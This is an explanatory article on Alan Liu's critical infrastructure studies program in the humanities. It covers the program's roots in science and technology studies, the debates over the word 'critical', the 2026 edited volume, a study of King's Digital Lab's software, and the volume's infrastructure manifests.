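# Alan Liu's critical infrastructure studies program

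## What critical infrastructure studies is and how the program began

Critical infrastructure studies is a research program in the humanities that the literary scholar Alan Liu proposed in 2015. Its aim is for humanities scholars to study and criticize the systems on which knowledge and social life depend, and to help build better ones. Those systems include water mains and power lines, but also libraries, publishing platforms, technical standards and the institutions that run them. The word "critical" describes the kind of study, whereas governments use "critical infrastructure" to mean systems such as power grids whose failure would bring a country to a halt. Protecting those systems is a separate field.

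Liu began in British Romantic literature with *Wordsworth: The Sense of History* (1989). In the 1990s he turned to information culture, the subject of his book on knowledge work, *The Laws of Cool* (2004). He taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 1987 to 2025 and led many projects there in the digital humanities (DH), the branch of the humanities that uses, builds and studies digital tools, archives and methods. He has recently written about how to judge knowledge in an age of AI. He edited the program's main book, *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities* (2026), with James Smithies and Urszula Pawlicka-Deger. Smithies is professor of digital humanities at the Australian National University and was the founding director of King's Digital Lab at King's College London. Pawlicka-Deger, who studies digital humanities laboratories, held a Marie Curie fellowship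 at King's and is now a research manager at the Wellcome Trust.

### The inheritance from science and technology studies

Infrastructure studies is about twenty years older than Liu's program. In their introduction to the 2026 volume, Liu, Pawlicka-Deger and Smithies trace the field to a small group in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. From the mid-1990s, Susan Leigh Star, Geoffrey Bowker, Paul Edwards and a few others observed the information systems of laboratories, medical facilities and other organizations. They studied knowledge infrastructure, meaning the people, institutions, tools and standards through which a society produces and shares knowledge.

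Star's essay "The Ethnography of Infrastructure" (1999) supplied the two axioms that Liu and his co-editors build on. One is that infrastructure "becomes visible upon breakdown." People give no thought to the server or bridge they rely on until a crash or a flood disrupts it. The other is that infrastructure is relational, meaning that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is dealing with it and what they are trying to do. The water system is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but a plumber sees it as something to repair and a city planner sees it as one variable in a plan. The stairs and doorjamb in front of a building are barriers for a person in a wheelchair.

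In the wheelchair case, the stairs work as the architect intended, and the difficulty is in the relation between the stairs and a person who needs to get in. Relationality therefore covers cases that breakdown cannot. The editors give it more weight because it turns a question about engineering into one about whom a system serves.

In *Science on the Run* (1994), a history of industrial geophysics at the company Schlumberger, Bowker coined the term "infrastructural inversion" for what happens when something in the background becomes an object of attention. A burst water main can cause this, and so can looking at the water system as a plumber rather than as a cook. Liu and colleagues think the inversion is strongest when it comes from a change of social standpoint.

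The anthropologist Brian Larkin corrected the breakdown axiom by arguing that infrastructure ranges from the invisible to "grand spectacles". Governments build some infrastructure precisely so that people will look at it, and the editors accept this point for national and geopolitical projects such as Donald Trump's border wall, the Three Gorges Dam and China's Belt and Road. Visible infrastructure is still relational. Everyone can see a border wall, but it protects some people and obstructs others.

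Critical infrastructure studies also draws on the history of technology. Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), on the electrification of Western societies, started the study of large technical systems, in which historians treat utility companies, financing and regulation as parts of the same system as the generators. In *Drafts for Against the Cultural Singularity (book in progress)*, Liu (2016) named Hughes's approach and the ethnography of Star and Bowker among the most influential accounts of infrastructure that digital humanists were citing. He especially recommended *Understanding Infrastructure*, a 2007 report to the US National Science Foundation co-written by Bowker, because it combined the two approaches.

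The word "infrastructure" entered English from French around 1927, at first for the fixed installations behind military operations, and its general use rose steeply only after 1960. Liu and his co-editors infer that infrastructure is a modern idea. They accept that roads and fortifications are ancient, but they consider it modern to think of such things as parts of a planned system with standards, codes and administrators. The media scholar Shannon Mattern, in *Scaffolding, Hard and Soft*, also dates the word's common use to the 1960s but holds that the idea has existed since the dawn of civilization. The disagreement depends largely on how explicit a notion has to be to count as an idea, and the program's later arguments about modern systems assume the editors' stricter reading.

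After the first work on infrastructure in science and technology studies (STS), scholars of cities, media, waste, race, literature and many other subjects took up the topic. The editors now place infrastructure among the subjects around which humanities scholars have organized whole fields, such as language, ideology, identity and media.

### From a question about the digital humanities to a program

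Liu came to infrastructure through an argument about his own field, the digital humanities. In *Where Is Cultural Criticism in the Digital Humanities?*, an essay that appeared in print in 2012, Liu (2011) praised two large-scale studies of literature for retaining cultural criticism: Franco Moretti's *Graphs, Maps, Trees* and Pascale Casanova's *The World Republic of Letters*, which treats world literature as a system with a core and a periphery. Digital humanists had a weaker reputation for such criticism. They built text corpora, encoding standards and analysis tools, but seemed to have no way of connecting that work to criticism of society at large, while scholars in the neighboring field of new media studies were critiquing Facebook and Google.

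Liu has since revised this judgment. In the 2026 introduction, he and his co-editors argue that the critical potential was there from the start, because people who build scholarly tools can also change them, whereas early media critics mostly commented from a distance. They concede that this contrast is a simplification. For example, Nicole Starosielski, who studies media infrastructure, now works directly with industry on the sustainability of undersea cable networks.

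A 2003 report to the National Science Foundation introduced the term "cyberinfrastructure" for the computing, data and networks used in the sciences, and the American Council of Learned Societies extended it to the humanities and social sciences in 2006. The term went out of fashion after 2007, but the systems kept growing, and digital humanists began holding meetings about them. Umeå University in Sweden hosted one in 2012, and annual workshops began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015.

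Liu proposed "critical infrastructure studies" at another such meeting, on 12 November 2015, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Lucy-Jane Walsh, a digital content analyst at the university, summarized the talk in *Digital Humanities Infrastructure Workshop*. Liu opened with the architect Eliel Saarinen's advice to design a thing by considering it in its next larger context. He argued that for digital humanists, that context was the university and then the society around it, so the new field would be the formal study of academic infrastructure in relation to society. He used "cultural singularity," the phrase in his title, to mean a condition in which every part of culture has come under a corporate framework. He wanted institutions to keep their own measures of success and use them to choose their infrastructure.

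On 2 May 2016 Liu posted drafts from the opening of a book on the subject, *Against the Cultural Singularity*, which he presented as a sequel to the 2012 essay. He planned to set out a method, survey the kinds of infrastructure that digital humanists might help create, and close with the idea of "development". The method, a way of criticizing infrastructure while working on it from inside, became the theoretical core of the program.

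The book has not appeared. Liu's biography on his site does not list it, and the contributors' notes to *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities* give *Friending the Past* (2018) as his most recent book. But parts of the drafts did reach print. In 2016 Liu compared breaking down publishers' paywalls to storming a university administration building in the 1970s, and the comparison appears again, almost word for word, in the 2026 introduction.

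A group formed within a year of the Canterbury talk. Its earliest dated record is a shared Zotero bibliography that Liu registered on 19 September 2016 for the Critical Infrastructure Collective (2016). The associates named there were mostly British: King's Digital Lab and the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London, University College London, the Sussex Humanities Lab and the School of Advanced Study. The Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY) was the American partner. The bibliography has four members, including Liu, Smithies and Jonathan Gray of King's College London.

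The Critical Infrastructure Collective is the group behind the website CIstudies.org, which may have launched somewhat later than the collective itself. The site holds a bibliography sorted by topic (water, transportation, materials and so on), an introductory "Primer," and pages for the program's events. The 2026 volume refers readers to the site throughout, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. Liu was adding films, articles and reports to the Zotero collection in December 2024 and January 2025, but in April 2026 the newest entry in the collective's list was still from 26 January 2025. The site seems to have stopped growing, though its main editor was seeing a book through the press during those fifteen months and may not have abandoned it.

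Liu lectured on the idea throughout 2017, and its scope widened. In the 2016 drafts he had described critical infrastructure studies as a mode of cultural studies. Less than ten months later, in *Toward Critical Infrastructure Studies*, given at the University of Connecticut on 23 February 2017, he tried out the reverse hypothesis, that today's cultural studies is a mode of critical infrastructure studies. This broader claim is harder to support, since a general theory of culture needs much more evidence than a study of university systems.

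At Duke University on 17 November 2017, in *What Infrastructure Assumes*, Liu proposed discussing infrastructure "verb first," starting from what it does. The editors do something similar in the 2026 introduction. In a corpus of more than a billion words of American English, they found that the verbs that most often accompany "infrastructure" are "build," "support" and "provide," with "destroy," "repair" and "crumble" further down the list.

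The program got its first large disciplinary audience on 6 January 2018, at the Modern Language Association convention in New York. Liu and Matthew K. Gold of the CUNY Graduate Center framed a session with Mattern, Smithies, Tung-Hui Hu and Tara McPherson. Smithies and Gold differed widely in what they hoped for from the field. In *Interrogating Global Humanities Infrastructure*, Smithies (2018) argued that critics now have to examine the computing systems that shape their own work. He doubted that anyone could resolve the resulting complexity, and expected the field to produce mainly a genre of writing about scholars' entanglement with their machines. In *Response to Critical Infrastructure Studies Panel*, Gold (2018) wanted more than writing, and thought the field could help move the systems of scholarly communication away from corporations and toward the faculty, staff and students who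 use them. King's Digital Lab held its own workshop that March.

In 2019 Liu gave an introductory lecture titled "Critical Infrastructure Studies — A Primer," first at Rice University in January, paired with a talk by Smithies, and then at the University of Texas at Austin in September. The Texas version, *Critical Infrastructure Studies* (2019), used the university's "Bridging Barriers" research initiative as its example. Liu asked an audience of system builders how many ways there are to understand what a bridge or a barrier is good for, and for whom, a question that restates Star's relational axiom.

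Pawlicka-Deger organized the two workshops of 2021, both online, as part of her fellowship at King's. Her announcement of the first, *Infrastructural Interventions* (2021), set out a more openly political agenda than Liu's. Speakers at the workshop, scheduled for 21 and 22 June, were to rethink infrastructure from social justice, feminist and decolonial perspectives, and to ask how DH infrastructure might challenge imbalances of power. Liu, who gave the keynote, had warned in 2016 against asking digital humanists to take on exaggerated responsibility for larger social problems.

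The second workshop, on 18 November, covered global systems of knowledge, data and computing and their effects on local conditions. Pawlicka-Deger (2021) explained in *Interrogating Global Traces of Infrastructure* that it took up this subject because people who want to intervene locally have to know how their infrastructure is tied to the wider world. The panel included Bowker and Edwards, from the original STS circle, whose field the program had inherited. They spoke alongside Jennifer Gabrys and Noortje Marres, with Gray in the chair, as Gray (2021) announced in *Workshop on "Interrogating Global Traces of Infrastructure"*.

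### The edited volume

The three editors were collecting proposals for a book by then, with a deadline of 15 December 2021. The University of Minnesota Press published the paperback on 20 January 2026, according to a bookseller's listing. Liu announced the free online edition on 1 June in a post to the Humanist mailing list, *Publication of open-access edition of Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities* (2026).

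The book has nineteen chapters in three parts. The first part, "Critical Infrastructure Studies (and Digital Humanities)," has six chapters that start from the wider field, including Matthew Hockenberry's on mapping supply chains and Martin Paul Eve's on shadow libraries, the online collections, such as Sci-Hub, that get around publishers' paywalls. The second part, "Digital Humanities (and Critical Infrastructure Studies)," has seven chapters on the infrastructure that digital humanists use and make. They include studies of digital humanities in India and China and an account of a volunteer wireless network in Philadelphia.

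The six shorter pieces in the last part, "(Re)envisioning Digital Humanities Infrastructure," are more speculative. One is an interactive story told through invented university emails from the Covid-19 pandemic, and another is a detailed plan for publishing multimedia e-books. Each chapter in the volume has an "infrastructure manifest," in which its authors list the main systems they relied on.

Liu and colleagues admit that some chapters could go in a different part. They ran the texts through topic modeling and clustering software to look for other arrangements. The software grouped Sarah Montoya's chapter on settler colonialism with the e-book plan and with Kyle Booten's proposal for subjective measures of scholarship. The editors kept their own arrangement, reasoning that they knew the field and had read this small set of texts closely.

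## How the program turns infrastructure into an object of critique

### Infrastructure as culture

In the 2016 drafts, Liu began from a dispute that digital humanists called "hack versus yack," over whether they should mainly build things or interpret and theorize as other humanities scholars do. He thought both camps already belonged to the critical tradition of the humanities. He asked what kind of criticism scholars could carry out only through digital humanities methods, and his answer was criticism of infrastructure.

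Liu argues that in late modernity, most of life and work goes on inside organizations. Those organizations run on shared systems, which depend on national electricity grids and the global internet. He concludes that the experience of infrastructure is, in practice, the experience of culture, and that critics of culture therefore have to deal with infrastructure.

Liu's evidence comes largely from everyday speech and film. People talk of car culture, cable TV culture and smartphone culture. *Blade Runner* (1982) portrays a whole society through its transport and media technology, and the *Mad Max* films do so through fuel and water supplies. Raymond Williams and Stuart Hall, two founders of British cultural studies, needed one word for the complexity of a society and used "culture". Liu thinks "infrastructure" can now serve that purpose. He concludes that whoever writes the next equivalent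 of E. P. Thompson's history of the working class, or of Judith Butler's work on gender, will have to write about infrastructure too.

The weak step in the argument is equating infrastructure with culture. A joke or a funeral may depend on phones and roads without being mainly an experience of them. Liu himself hedges this step ("it may be that"), and his conclusion requires only the weaker claim that infrastructure shapes class, gender and work so heavily that a critic who ignores it will misunderstand them.

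In his 2017 Connecticut lecture, Liu put the point in Marxist terms. Marxists traditionally separate a society's material base, its economic production, from the superstructure of law, art and ideas that rests on it. Liu asked what becomes of that distinction when "smart" systems are both material and virtual. *Back to the Screen?* (2018), a post on the blog frettings on the blank by a student in his graduate course that year, quotes the lecture's answer: "Superstructure has become compressed into infrastructure, and vice versa". The student concluded that if culture and infrastructure are on the same level, no layer of a video game is more real than another, and the picture on the screen deserves as much attention as the chip. Some media theorists instead dig below the screen to the software, then to the hardware, then to the minerals in the hardware, as if the lowest layer were the real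 one.

### Criticism from inside

Critique, in the humanities, means analysis that exposes the assumptions and power relations behind what seems natural. Liu describes it as usually having three moments. The critic first shows that something people take for a firm foundation has no foundation itself. Every society has to allocate goods somehow, for example, but no particular way is necessary, and each survives because institutions and beliefs sustain it. Critics then apply the argument to themselves, since they too depend on the system for their living, often as tenured academics. Liu associates this worry with the years after the protests of May 1968.

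In the last moment of critique, the critic tries to use that complicity. Michel Foucault wrote of "specific intellectuals" who act on the institution they belong to. Michel de Certeau argued that people who cannot leave a system can still use it in ways its planners did not intend, as jaywalkers do with a city's streets.

Liu observed that digital humanists mostly adopt only this tactical moment. For example, they build another publishing platform without first proving again that commercial publishing lacks an ultimate justification. He called the style "lightly-antifoundationalist," where "lightly" refers to how much doubt about foundations is useful to someone who has to work on a system. The critic no longer has to justify this doubt in full, but must keep some of it as a working assumption, because nobody would try to alter a system that they thought had to be the way it is.

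Liu found the same attitude in several other writers. Smithies had proposed "postfoundationalism" in *Digital Humanities, Postfoundationalism, Postindustrial Culture* (2014), borrowing the term from theorists who had given up on secure foundations for knowledge but still held that some interpretations are truer than others. Smithies was involved in a digital archive of the Canterbury earthquakes in New Zealand, and he wanted an argument that would persuade universities to count such work as research. So he treated each output as a snapshot of continuing work that brings scholars nearer to the truth.

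The term "critical technical practice" comes from the computer scientist Philip Agre, who used it in a late-1990s essay about trying to reform AI research. It means technical work that examines its own assumptions as it proceeds. In a passage that Liu took from the media scholar Michael Dieter, Agre wrote that "critical" in this sense "does not call for pessimism and destruction". He wanted technical workers to better understand the conditions and goals of their work. Liu applied the idea to scholarly tools and did not discuss AI in these drafts.

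The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour supplied "compositionism," the view that people build knowledge from mixed and imperfect materials, so nothing can absolutely ground or refute it.

Liu uses these ideas to describe an attitude to technical work. To explain how organizations come to have their systems, he turned to neoinstitutionalism, a sociology that explains the form of organizations by shared beliefs, norms and rules as well as by efficiency. In 1995 the sociologist W. Richard Scott sorted these influences into three "pillars", which are the regulative (roughly, rules), the normative (obligations) and the cultural-cognitive (things taken for granted). If a university buys a commercial platform for its courses, the obvious explanation is that the platform saves staff time. A neoinstitutionalist would also ask whether a regulator demanded it, whether administrators felt that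 any serious university ought to have one, and whether anybody had imagined teaching without it.

Neoinstitutionalism gives Liu's premise about culture a mechanism. Sociologists of this school treat information technology as one of the "carriers" of an organization's beliefs and practices, so people take in those beliefs partly by using the systems. The theory also leaves room for change, because if efficiency does not dictate a system's form, people can argue about that form and rebuild it. As far as Liu knew, nobody had yet brought neoinstitutionalism directly into infrastructure studies. It has since faded from the program's theory, and in the 2026 introduction Liu and colleagues mention it only in passing, mainly as the source of the "pillar" metaphor.

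### Working for some, broken for others

In 2026, Liu and colleagues took the new step of joining Star's two axioms, that people notice infrastructure when it breaks and that its character depends on who is dealing with it. Together, the axioms imply that a system can be broken for one group while it works for another. Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that infrastructure works for some people and "for that very reason, is broken for others." They call infrastructure "systematically antisystemic". Modern planners describe a water network as one coherent system for a whole population, but the editors argue that it also embodies the divisions within that population. Their examples include the anthropologist Nikhil Anand's work on water systems that harmed marginalized residents of Mumbai and of Flint, Michigan.

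The harshest example is the city bench with protrusions that stop homeless people from sleeping on it. The bench is infrastructure for someone waiting for a bus but an obstacle for a person with nowhere to sleep, even though it is undamaged. A flight of stairs is a similar obstacle for a wheelchair user, but somebody paid for the protrusions in order to keep one group of people from using the bench in one way. Repairing a damaged bench to its specification would therefore also restore the barrier to sleeping on it.

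For this example, the editors refer to a list of resources that R. Baker put online in 2018. Baker also describes the artist Sarah Ross's "Archisuits," outfits shaped to fit over particular structures in Los Angeles, which let the wearer lie flat on a bench designed to prevent it. The suits illustrate de Certeau's tactics well because they defeat the bench's purpose without changing the bench.

Inferring design from unequal effects requires care because it can involve three separate claims: that a system serves people unequally, that it serves some because it fails others, and that someone meant it to fail them. The stairs support only the first. A builder can add a ramp without making the stairs worse for people who walk, so their convenience never depended on keeping the wheelchair user out, and the architect may have been following custom. A paywall fits the editors' formula better, because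 the publisher's income depends on turning away readers who have not paid. The bench also involves a purpose, but its shape is not conclusive evidence of one, since a central armrest also helps an older person stand up. Minutes or purchase orders would be better evidence.

Liu and colleagues partly respect these differences. They introduce the bench with the words "more cruelly," which marks it as a step beyond the ordinary case. But they also compare the divisions that infrastructure embodies to fractures in a pane of glass that social forces always meant to be broken, which attributes a purpose to every case. Neoinstitutionalism would have helped them, because it can explain how organizations that copy one another and follow rules nobody has reexamined build systems that exclude people without anyone intending it.

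The parties may also disagree about which system is broken. In his chapter in the volume, *Shadow Libraries and Pirate Infrastructures*, Eve starts from Star's axiom about breakdown and infers that something must have gone wrong with academic publishing, because scholars now talk about it constantly. Five companies handle most scientific publishing, some of them with profit margins above 35 percent. Advocates of free access argue that paywalls on medical research cost lives. Shadow libraries act on that argument by copying the literature. Library Genesis, for example, holds 33 terabytes of books and more than 60 terabytes of articles on behalf of Sci-Hub. Readers without a subscription see the paywall as the breakdown, while publishers think the paywall works and see Sci-Hub as the breakdown.

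Courts and activists also disagree among themselves. American courts have awarded publishers millions of dollars in damages against Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub. India has more liberal rules on educational copying, and when Eve wrote, Elbakyan was still defending a suit by Elsevier and two other publishers in the Delhi High Court. Many of Sci-Hub's sympathizers value it as a way to press for reform, but Elbakyan considers the site a goal in itself and expects it to outlast the paywalls.

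Eve calls shadow libraries a symptom of what is wrong with publishing. He also counts them as part of its infrastructure, partly because some are durable. Anyone could rebuild Library Genesis, for example, from its publicly available files. He asks who would do the copyediting, typesetting and preservation if universities stopped paying publishers.

The editors read the chapter as showing that brokenness is "profoundly undecidable", which seems too strong. Neither side denies that paywalls keep readers out, or that Sci-Hub copies articles without the publishers' permission. They disagree about which of these is wrong, and people can argue that question on its merits, for instance by appealing to the right to health in international human rights declarations, which Eve cites. The case does show a limit of the relational method. A scholar can use the method to find out who gains and who loses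 from a system, but needs an ethical argument to decide whose complaint should prevail.

### The dispute over the word "critical"

Other scholars questioned early on whether the program needed the word "critical." In August 2016 Lori Emerson, director of the Media Archaeology Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for the history of computing within the Society for the History of Technology, what the word added to the existing field of infrastructure studies. In a follow-up message, Emerson (2016) recalled finding the term in Liu's drafts and wondered whether it named an established branch of the field or an idiosyncratic one.

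Most of the replies survive in a thread that the historian Sharon Traweek titled *critical infrastructures/criticality/critical studies/critical theory* (2016). Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, wrote that in his research communities the phrase would mean studies of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. He also quoted a definition he and his colleagues used, which included the point that one organization's system often becomes another's infrastructure. This is close to Star's relational axiom, although it comes from engineering and Randell drew no social criticism from it. Gerard Alberts agreed with Randell about the phrase but accepted that a critical theory of infrastructure was possible. Traweek reminded everyone that they were using words from different fields, often without knowing one another's meanings.

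Paul Edwards (2016), a founder of infrastructure studies, distinguished the two readings of "critical infrastructure" and considered Emerson's new and still rare. The earliest use of the phrase he knew of came from a US presidential commission in 1997–98, which studied how a failure in one system could spread to others. He also doubted that anyone could distinguish Emerson's sense of the phrase from the infrastructure studies STS scholars already practiced.

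The historian of computing Thomas Haigh made the same objection more bluntly. He argued that "critical" is useful in "critical management studies" because most management scholarship is uncritical, but that scholars in STS and media studies take socially informed approaches without the label. He thought people who already identified with infrastructure studies might take the word as a challenge. He also found it ambiguous, since it could mean critical thinking, which everyone favors, or critical theory, which not everyone would want to place above history or anthropology.

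JD Fleming, who teaches English at Simon Fraser University, was the harshest critic. He argued that literary scholars attach "critical" to a practical activity in order to claim authority over it, which he considered a game within literary academia. He predicted that the new field would bring its members publications, invitations and tenure, and that no engineer would ever need it. He offered no evidence beyond his knowledge of English departments, and a career motive does not make an argument false. His prediction about engineers, at least, could be tested.

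David Ribes of the University of Washington saw more value in the word. At computing conferences full of enthusiasts, he wrote, it had brought together researchers who wanted to ask who loses from a technology and who does the hidden work. But some had come to use it as a label for themselves, and condemned inequalities without showing how they came about. Ribes wrote that scholars in his own tradition, including Star and Bowker, had almost always argued both that infrastructure enables people to do things and that it benefits some more than others and leaves some out of sight. They criticized carefully, because some systems, such as those behind climate science, are fragile and worth protecting.

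The most serious objection is that the program is redundant, and the 2026 introduction does not fully answer it. Ribes's summary of the older tradition already contains most of what the editors derive by combining Star's axioms. The editors also claim that infrastructure is broken for some people because it works for others, which is true in some cases but has to be shown for each one. The program is more plausibly new in asking humanities scholars to build as well as criticize.

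### Critique and repair

Building has its own danger, which Liu had described three months before the SIGCIS exchange. Tactical critics work closely with what they criticize, sometimes in partnership with it. Liu compared them to late-twentieth-century factory workers whose employers let them stop the production line when they saw a fault. The company invites the criticism and profits from it. He wrote that this kind of critique risks "being swallowed up by the system," but it lets the critic get close enough to see where the system could change.

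Engagement and absorption both come from closeness to the institution. The drafts contain no test for telling an engaged critic from an absorbed one, but the factory example suggests one. Workers who stop the line improve the product but gain no say in what the factory makes or who owns it. By analogy, to count as engaged, a digital humanist would have to point to a change the institution made against its own preference.

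In 2026 the editors also take up an attack on critique from within the humanities. In *The Limits of Critique* (2015), the literary scholar Rita Felski objected to the habit of reading with suspicion, as if every text hid something the critic must dig out. Latour, a major influence on her, had compared critique to a hammer, which can break walls and idols but cannot repair or assemble anything. He added that breaking the wall makes sense only if something truer stands behind it.

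Liu and colleagues answer Latour partly by pointing out that his scene of walls, hammers and holes is itself a scene of infrastructure, which is true but has no bearing on whether he is right. More substantially, they accept that knowledge infrastructures are constructed at every level, and they note that Latour's words for what critique cannot do, such as "repair" and "take care," are also used by a movement within infrastructure studies. Scholars such as Steven Jackson, Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel study maintenance as a counterweight to Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation. The editors present their own field as an experiment in critique that both breaks and repairs, and they hope it can help make critique "whole again".

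This brings the program close to Agre and to the careful criticism that Ribes described. It also changes Liu's 2016 plan, because the argument that modern systems are "antisystemic" is largely an exposure of false foundations. In 2016, Liu wanted digital humanists to drop that kind of exposure and keep the tactical moment of critique.

Repair also requires deciding what counts as working order. A publisher would repair scholarly communication by shutting down Sci-Hub, while an open-access advocate would remove the paywall. By the editors' standards, better infrastructure is "more just, caring, and sustainable". But a publisher could defend the paywall as sustainable because it funds copyediting, and a patient could call it unjust, so anyone who applies these standards will sometimes have to choose between them.

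## How the program proposes to change infrastructure

### From the university outward

In the 2016 drafts, Liu proposed an indirect route to social change. Scholars can change the systems that universities use. Universities share many of those systems with business, law, medicine, government and the media, so some academic values could reach those institutions through the technology. The plan relies on the neoinstitutionalist idea that technology carries an organization's beliefs. Liu called the systems "shared but contested," because values also travel from business into universities. He wanted digital humanists to help decide which values should pass in each direction.

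He described such systems with Star's term "boundary object," which means something that several groups share but understand differently. It stays consistent enough for the groups to cooperate while letting each adapt it. A map, for example, can serve both a delivery company and a botanist who marks plant sightings on it.

Liu's example is the content management system, software that lets people write and publish web pages without coding. A company can set it up to require managers' approval for every page, while a community group can use the same software to let any member write. Liu observed that scholars' use of these systems swings between a corporate "managed" philosophy and an "open community" one. If scholars improved the tools for open contribution, a company running the same software might get them too. Liu was content to call such work "building" rather than "activism."

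*Object of Study*, the introduction to the 2026 volume by Liu, Pawlicka-Deger and Smithies, describes two further channels. Universities teach hundreds of millions of students a year, and scholars can set an example of how a society ought to settle questions of fairness and truth. Neither channel needs shared software, but both are harder to trace because graduates pick up their habits from many places besides a university's computing systems.

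The introduction's fullest example of rebuilt software is Mukurtu, a content management system for sharing Indigenous cultural heritage. Kimberly Christen and Craig Dietrich developed it with members of the Warumungu community in Australia by adapting Drupal, a general-purpose system. Mukurtu controls access through "cultural protocols," which follow a community's own conventions about who may see what. An item may be open to the public, only to members of the group, or only to women or men. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the usual internet assumption that openness means the same thing for everyone.

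Digital humanists campaign against paywalls, but Mukurtu also restricts access. Publishers restrict articles to sell access, whereas the Warumungu set their own rules for material they regard as theirs to look after. Digital humanists therefore cannot treat openness as a value that applies everywhere, and Liu and colleagues endorse principles of Indigenous data governance, including "authority to control," alongside the principle that data should be accessible.

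Mukurtu supports only part of Liu's argument. It shows that people can build different values into ordinary software, but those values came from the Warumungu and moved into scholarly software. Showing that values can move out of scholarly software, as Liu proposes, would require an organization outside the university that adopted a system scholars had changed, kept the changed feature switched on, and worked differently as a result. The editors' case for Mukurtu is about its design, which cannot show whether any organization has done this.

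Some contributors to the volume prefer to skip the university stage. The chapter on Philadelphia's volunteer wireless network urges digital humanists to join community technology projects near where they live and work. Maya Dodd and Sharika Parmar want digital humanists in India to contribute directly to national infrastructure. Helping a neighborhood get online does not require waiting for values to spread through a content management system, but it reaches fewer people than changing widely used software would.

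### What one laboratory runs on

Liu's program begins with scholars changing their own university's systems, and a study of King's Digital Lab gives some idea of how free they are to do that. In *Critical Studies of Tech Stacks*, Pawlicka-Deger, Ciula and Vieira catalogued the software and hardware the lab used to develop projects. Arianna Ciula directs the lab and Miguel Vieira is its principal research software engineer, so the study partly describes their own work. Pawlicka-Deger collected the data between February and December 2021 from internal documents and public code repositories, and interviewed 25 people.

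The catalogue has 220 technologies, from programming languages to chat platforms. It lists 165 as open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and modify the code, and 56, about a quarter, as proprietary. (These figures add up to 221, and the catalogue gives its percentages as approximate.) Companies supplied 88 of the technologies, or 40 percent, more than any other sector, while universities supplied only 32. Firms such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft supplied 27 percent of the open-source tools. That is about 45 tools, or roughly half of everything that companies supplied.

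Pawlicka-Deger and colleagues call the lab's culture "open-source pragmatism." The staff prefer open tools because they can inspect and adapt them, but accept commercial ones when the work or the university requires it. In 2022, after a European data protection authority objected to Google Analytics, the lab chose GoAccess, an open-source alternative that protects visitors' privacy. But it kept using Slack, a commercial chat platform that the university's IT department does not support, because the team already relied on it.

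These counts measure the variety of the lab's tools better than its dependence on them. They include technologies that the lab had only considered or already retired, and they leave out open-source code libraries, which were too numerous to list. Microsoft Teams counts once, like any minor utility, even though King's made it the main platform for remote communication during the pandemic.

The study's findings are discouraging for the first step of Liu's route. Large universities choose their main systems centrally, for security, cost and integration, and rarely share the decision with local units. In 2020 the lab moved its project management data from Google Drive to Microsoft's SharePoint to comply with university policy, regardless of what its staff thought of either product. Using Slack was a small act of resistance, but the university did not change its systems as a result.

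This university laboratory also tended to avoid software built in universities because it doubted that the software would be maintained. In 2017 its staff assessed Omeka, a well-known university-built system for online collections, and decided that it was too hard to customize and sustain for their purposes. They used Django, a web framework from a nonprofit organization, instead. If it is hard to get one university to adopt another's tools, persuading businesses seems unlikely to be easier.

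The lab took in business methods more easily. It adapted its project management from "Agile" development, a family of methods common in the technology industry, then published its own templates and guidance for anyone to use, so methods can also spread outward from the lab. Open source is the study's best candidate for a value that crosses sectors, since both companies and scholars practice it. But Pawlicka-Deger and colleagues point out that companies also make money from open software, for instance by selling the cloud services it runs on. A firm can therefore adopt an open license without sharing a scholar's reasons for doing so.

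### The infrastructure manifest

Scholars have to identify the systems they depend on before they can change them. The editors' tool for this is the infrastructure manifest, which they explain in the *Appendix* to *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities*. The volume includes 25 completed manifests, with at least one each for the introduction and every chapter. Most cover only what the author used to write the chapter, but two document platforms that a chapter discusses.

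The form is a spreadsheet. Its rows are kinds of infrastructure:

- land, materials, energy and transportation
- buildings, civic systems such as roads, and institutional services
- labor and research content, such as libraries and archives
- tools, networked platforms and high-performance computing

Authors can add their own rows. In the columns they describe each infrastructure, name its control point and mark whether it is open or public, proprietary, or both. They rate how heavily they used it, how reliable it was and how satisfied they were, each from 1 to 10. The last two columns are for ethical concerns and comments.

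The control point is the owner, regulator or manager who governs access to an infrastructure or its use. This column is the most useful for the program's purposes because it identifies who could take access away. In *Infrastructure Manifest (v. 1.0)*, Arun Jacob, a co-author of the chapter told through invented emails, explains that his University of Toronto login works only while his fees are paid and he is in good standing. Without it he would lose his email and the library's journals. Whole institutions can lose access too. YouTube once temporarily terminated Cornell University Library's entire account over "sensitive content" in lecture videos.

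The editors set five goals for manifests. They designed this first version only to show the range of infrastructure behind a piece of scholarship, and leave it to others to quantify infrastructure, reveal dependence on dominant suppliers, show geopolitical and cultural differences, and compare costs and harms. They accept that individual forms are of limited use for finding patterns, and would like machine-readable manifests from hundreds or thousands of authors.

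Liu and colleagues compare the manifest's mission to that of "Datasheets for Datasets," a machine learning proposal by Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern, Briana Vecchione and colleagues. The creators of a dataset use a datasheet to explain such things as why they made the dataset, how they collected it and what it is suited for. They can describe their own decisions, but the author of a manifest mostly describes systems that somebody else built.

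### Checking Liu's entries

Liu's *Infrastructure Manifest (v. 1.0)*, written for the introduction, is among the more detailed manifests. He lists the unceded Chumash land under his university and his home, and the Starbucks where he works two or more days a week. He could not identify who controls the supply of rare metals in his devices, and he considers that ignorance itself an ethical concern. About half of his research materials were open access, and the rest were behind paywalls.

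Liu estimates that 95 percent of his software is proprietary, even though the program he founded aims to free scholarship from corporate systems. The true share may be a little lower. At least two of the seventeen programs and online services he names are open source (Zotero and, apparently, the text editor Notepad++), so by simple count at most 88 percent are proprietary. At King's Digital Lab, the proprietary share was a quarter. The difference is partly due to the kind of work, since the lab builds software and Liu was writing an essay, mostly in Word and Google Docs.

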